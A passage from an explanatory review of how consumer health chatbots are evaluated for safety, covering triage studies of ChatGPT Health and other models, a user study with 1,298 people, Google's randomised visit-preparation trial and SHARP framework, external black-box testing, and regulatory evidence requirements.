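Several studies in 2026 used chosen cases like these to test triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The best known is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 case descriptions and made 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and whether relatives had played down the symptoms. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency.

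In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to cases that people could have managed at home.

The 52% comes from 64 responses to only four case descriptions, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test with textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. The study is good evidence that the tool could mishandle certain emergencies, but the 52% is not an estimate of its error rate across all emergencies.

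#### The format of the answer

Results also depend on the answer format. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models the basic version of each of the 60 cases. When the models had to choose a letter, as in the original test, they recommended too little care in 17% of responses to the four emergency descriptions. When the researchers rewrote the cases as patients' messages and let the models reply in prose, the figure rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models received the same messages but had to choose a letter.

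Every prose reply counted as an error advised the patient to see someone the same day. Many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a ketone test was high. Two language models converted the replies into letters and classed this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours. A physician checked two of these replies and considered both safe.

Whether these answers are safe depends partly on what patients would do after reading them. Someone who has no ketone test at home might go straight to hospital or wait until the morning. Neither study asked patients what they would do. An end-user panel could help to answer this if researchers showed its members the answers and asked where they would go and when.

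#### Asking before advising

A single reply also leaves out the rest of the conversation. Hua and colleagues revealed the details of each case in up to three stages and tested what 11 models recommended at each stage. The models had instructions to be brief, safe and action-oriented. At stages where the right response was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so without also making a recommendation.

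This standard is stricter than that of Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who consider conditional advice a reasonable first reply. The labels may also contain mistakes, because GPT-5.5 helped construct the cases and a medical trainee, rather than an experienced clinician, reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. But the test does check whether the chatbot had enough information to answer, which a panel rating finished answers would easily miss.

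#### Other warning signs

Newer models still make triage errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 to high-risk cases involving breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care four times, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight times and Grok 4.1 eleven times. Even if the 50 responses were independent, ChatGPT-5.5's four errors would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 2% to 19%.

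Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots recommended too little care for 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

Some safety features appear outside the answer itself. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 responses to a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none after the researchers added normal blood test results to the same case. A panel that saw only the text, in a standard format, couldn't have noticed the difference.

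### When people ask the questions themselves

Bean and colleagues provide the best evidence that rating an answer differs from using it. They tested 1,298 people in the UK in 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

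Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. Some discussed the symptoms with one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or the NHS website. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

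The conversations suggest that people often left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the information needed, and in nine of those the person never added more. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations.

People also struggled to choose between the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

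The models were sometimes at fault too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

A panel that rated the models' answers to the full scenarios would have missed most of this. Rating the conversations would have helped, because a clinician could see when a model should have asked another question. But even a good conversation doesn't show whether the person remembered the right suggestion and acted on it.

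Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real people did with the models. Some models scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition when fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded in the matching scenario. When GPT-4o played the patients, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but it did well on different scenarios than real people did.

The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. The participants weren't ill, so they may have put in less effort than someone with a frightening headache would. Choosing the wrong level of care isn't always harmful, although people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to current chatbots, but the study is a strong reason to test those chatbots with real users.

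### Following people to their appointments

Google ran a randomised study from November 2025 to May 2026, reported in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invited adult users of the Google Health app to use a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's appointment. One group used an agent that gathered background information, explained what to expect and built a list of questions for the doctor. The control group used the same Gemini model with minimal instructions. The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 people.

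| | Agent | Control |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients, straight afterwards** | | |
| Felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| **Clinicians, reading the conversations** | | |
| Comprehensive at every step | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Medically safe at every step | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| **Patients, two weeks later** | | |
| The visit matched expectations | 78.3% | 69.2% |
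| Raised the topics they had prepared | 71.7% | 69.2% |

The agent clearly made people feel better prepared. The follow-up questions are more relevant because they cover what happened at the appointment. But only 59 respondents had seen a clinician by then, 46 from the agent group and 13 from the control group. Detecting even a ten-point improvement would take about 300 people in each group.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the agent was more useful without being less safe, because the difference in safety ratings was not significant. But the clinicians rated only 189 of the agent's conversations and 83 from the control group, so the agent's safety rating could be anywhere from about eight points worse to three points better. They also saw only conversations in which people had finished preparing. This excluded the 42% of all conversations that ended earlier, and people may have given up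 on some of the worst ones.

Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. This supports collecting both, but it is weaker evidence that the two sets of ratings are unrelated. The researchers tested for correlations stronger than 0.3, so they could have missed a smaller one. The clinicians also gave nearly every conversation high marks for safety, which left little variation for patients' ratings to correlate with.

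In a larger study, researchers could ask the doctors whether the preparation helped, and check medical records for missed diagnoses or unnecessary tests. That would be slow and expensive, but it would measure harm more directly than any rating.

### How Google combines the methods

Since each method misses something, developers usually combine several. Google's framework for doing this is SHARP (safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation). *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google used it on Fitbit Insights explorer, an experimental chatbot that answered questions about users' sleep, exercise and heart data, and on an expanded version called Ask Coach.

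| Method | Who or what | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist raters | 18 graduates aged 20 to 40 | Judging helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation |
| Specialist raters | 15 physicians and scientists | Judging possible harm and agreement with medical consensus |
| Autoraters | Language models and simpler programs | Applying many of the same criteria to more answers |
| Adversarial testing | 19,490 queries | Provoking harmful or inappropriate replies |
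| Staged release | 13,300 users | Finding problems that appear in real use |

The generalists did not rate safety, because the team thought this needed specialist knowledge. The specialists had to assume that the user believed the answer and acted on it, then judge how severe and how likely any harm would be. Bean and colleagues' results show why developers also need to find out what users would actually do with an answer.

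Training the raters seems to have affected their agreement more than the type of question did. Agreement was slightly higher with yes/no questions than with Likert scales (a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 versus 0.21), but the difference was not significant. Interactive practice with feedback raised agreement from 0.22 to 0.80.

The staged release lasted five months. The team also surveyed 383 users, interviewed 30 and had 20 keep diaries. Many users didn't know what to ask, which a panel working from prepared questions could not have discovered. Others complained that the answers were obvious or ignored earlier conversations. The team responded by adding suggested questions and a memory to the expanded version.

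These problems were about usefulness rather than harm. A release to 13,300 people could reveal fairly rare harms, but only if someone noticed and reported them. A user who followed bad advice and got worse might not connect the two.

The test sets for human raters, with 385 and 415 queries, were also small for judging safety. Even if every answer to the larger set were safe, the true rate of harm could be as high as 0.7%. The adversarial set was far larger, but it covered topics such as hate, harassment and sexually explicit content rather than missed diagnoses.

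Google has since collected far more ratings. In October 2025, Google Research reported more than 1 million human annotations and over 100,000 hours of human evaluation for its health coach. Those totals don't show how many different answers people rated, which is the number that matters for detecting rare harms.

### Testing from outside the company

Google tested its own products in these studies. Outside researchers can test consumer chatbots too, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did, but it is often difficult. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had to use other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region.

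In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether consumer chatbots give different people different health advice, and whether the chatbots agree too readily with users' beliefs. Simple factual questions produced stable answers, so the researchers needed long conversations in which a user might keep playing down chest pain. They couldn't tell whether a chatbot was using someone's location, account history or earlier conversations, and couldn't always reset it to a clean state.

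Companies' terms of service and bot detection restricted large-scale tests. Researchers can avoid some of these restrictions by connecting their own software to the underlying model, but then they can't test features that exist only in the consumer product. The conversations were also hard to judge, because a chatbot can be too reassuring without stating anything false. Companies change their products without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

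Gorijavolu and colleagues make a good case for better access. They want companies to disclose which personal information can affect health answers, label each version, and give researchers permission to test products at scale. Their paper doesn't measure how chatbots behave, so it isn't evidence that chatbots treat people differently.

### What regulators ask for

Medical device rules already require some of the evidence that panels can't provide. Gorijavolu and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration can order manufacturers of certain devices to collect safety and effectiveness data after launch. The EU requires device manufacturers to monitor their products as part of their quality systems. The researchers want similar monitoring for chatbots that advise patients, with regular safety reports. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that regulators may also need to require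 safety tests before launch, as they do for medical devices.

In both places, whether the device rules apply depends largely on what the developer says the product is for. Google Research describes its health coach as "Not a medical device" and says it is for general wellness and fitness. People may still ask such a product about chest pain, so a developer's evidence should cover how people use the product as well as its stated purpose.

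| Safety claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People understand the advice | Intended users, including poor readers, explain in their own words what they would do next |
| People can follow the advice in their own lives | People rate answers to their own questions, then report later what they did |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are harmful | Clinicians check about 3,000 independent answers to realistic questions and find none harmful |
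| The chatbot recognises emergencies | Clinicians assess its advice on many different emergencies, including conversations in which details emerge gradually |
| People make better decisions with the chatbot | A randomised study compares people using it with people using their normal sources |
| The chatbot improves health or prevents harm | A larger randomised study follows people's diagnoses, treatment and hospital visits |
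| The chatbot stays safe after updates | The developer labels each version, repeats the tests and investigates reports of harm |
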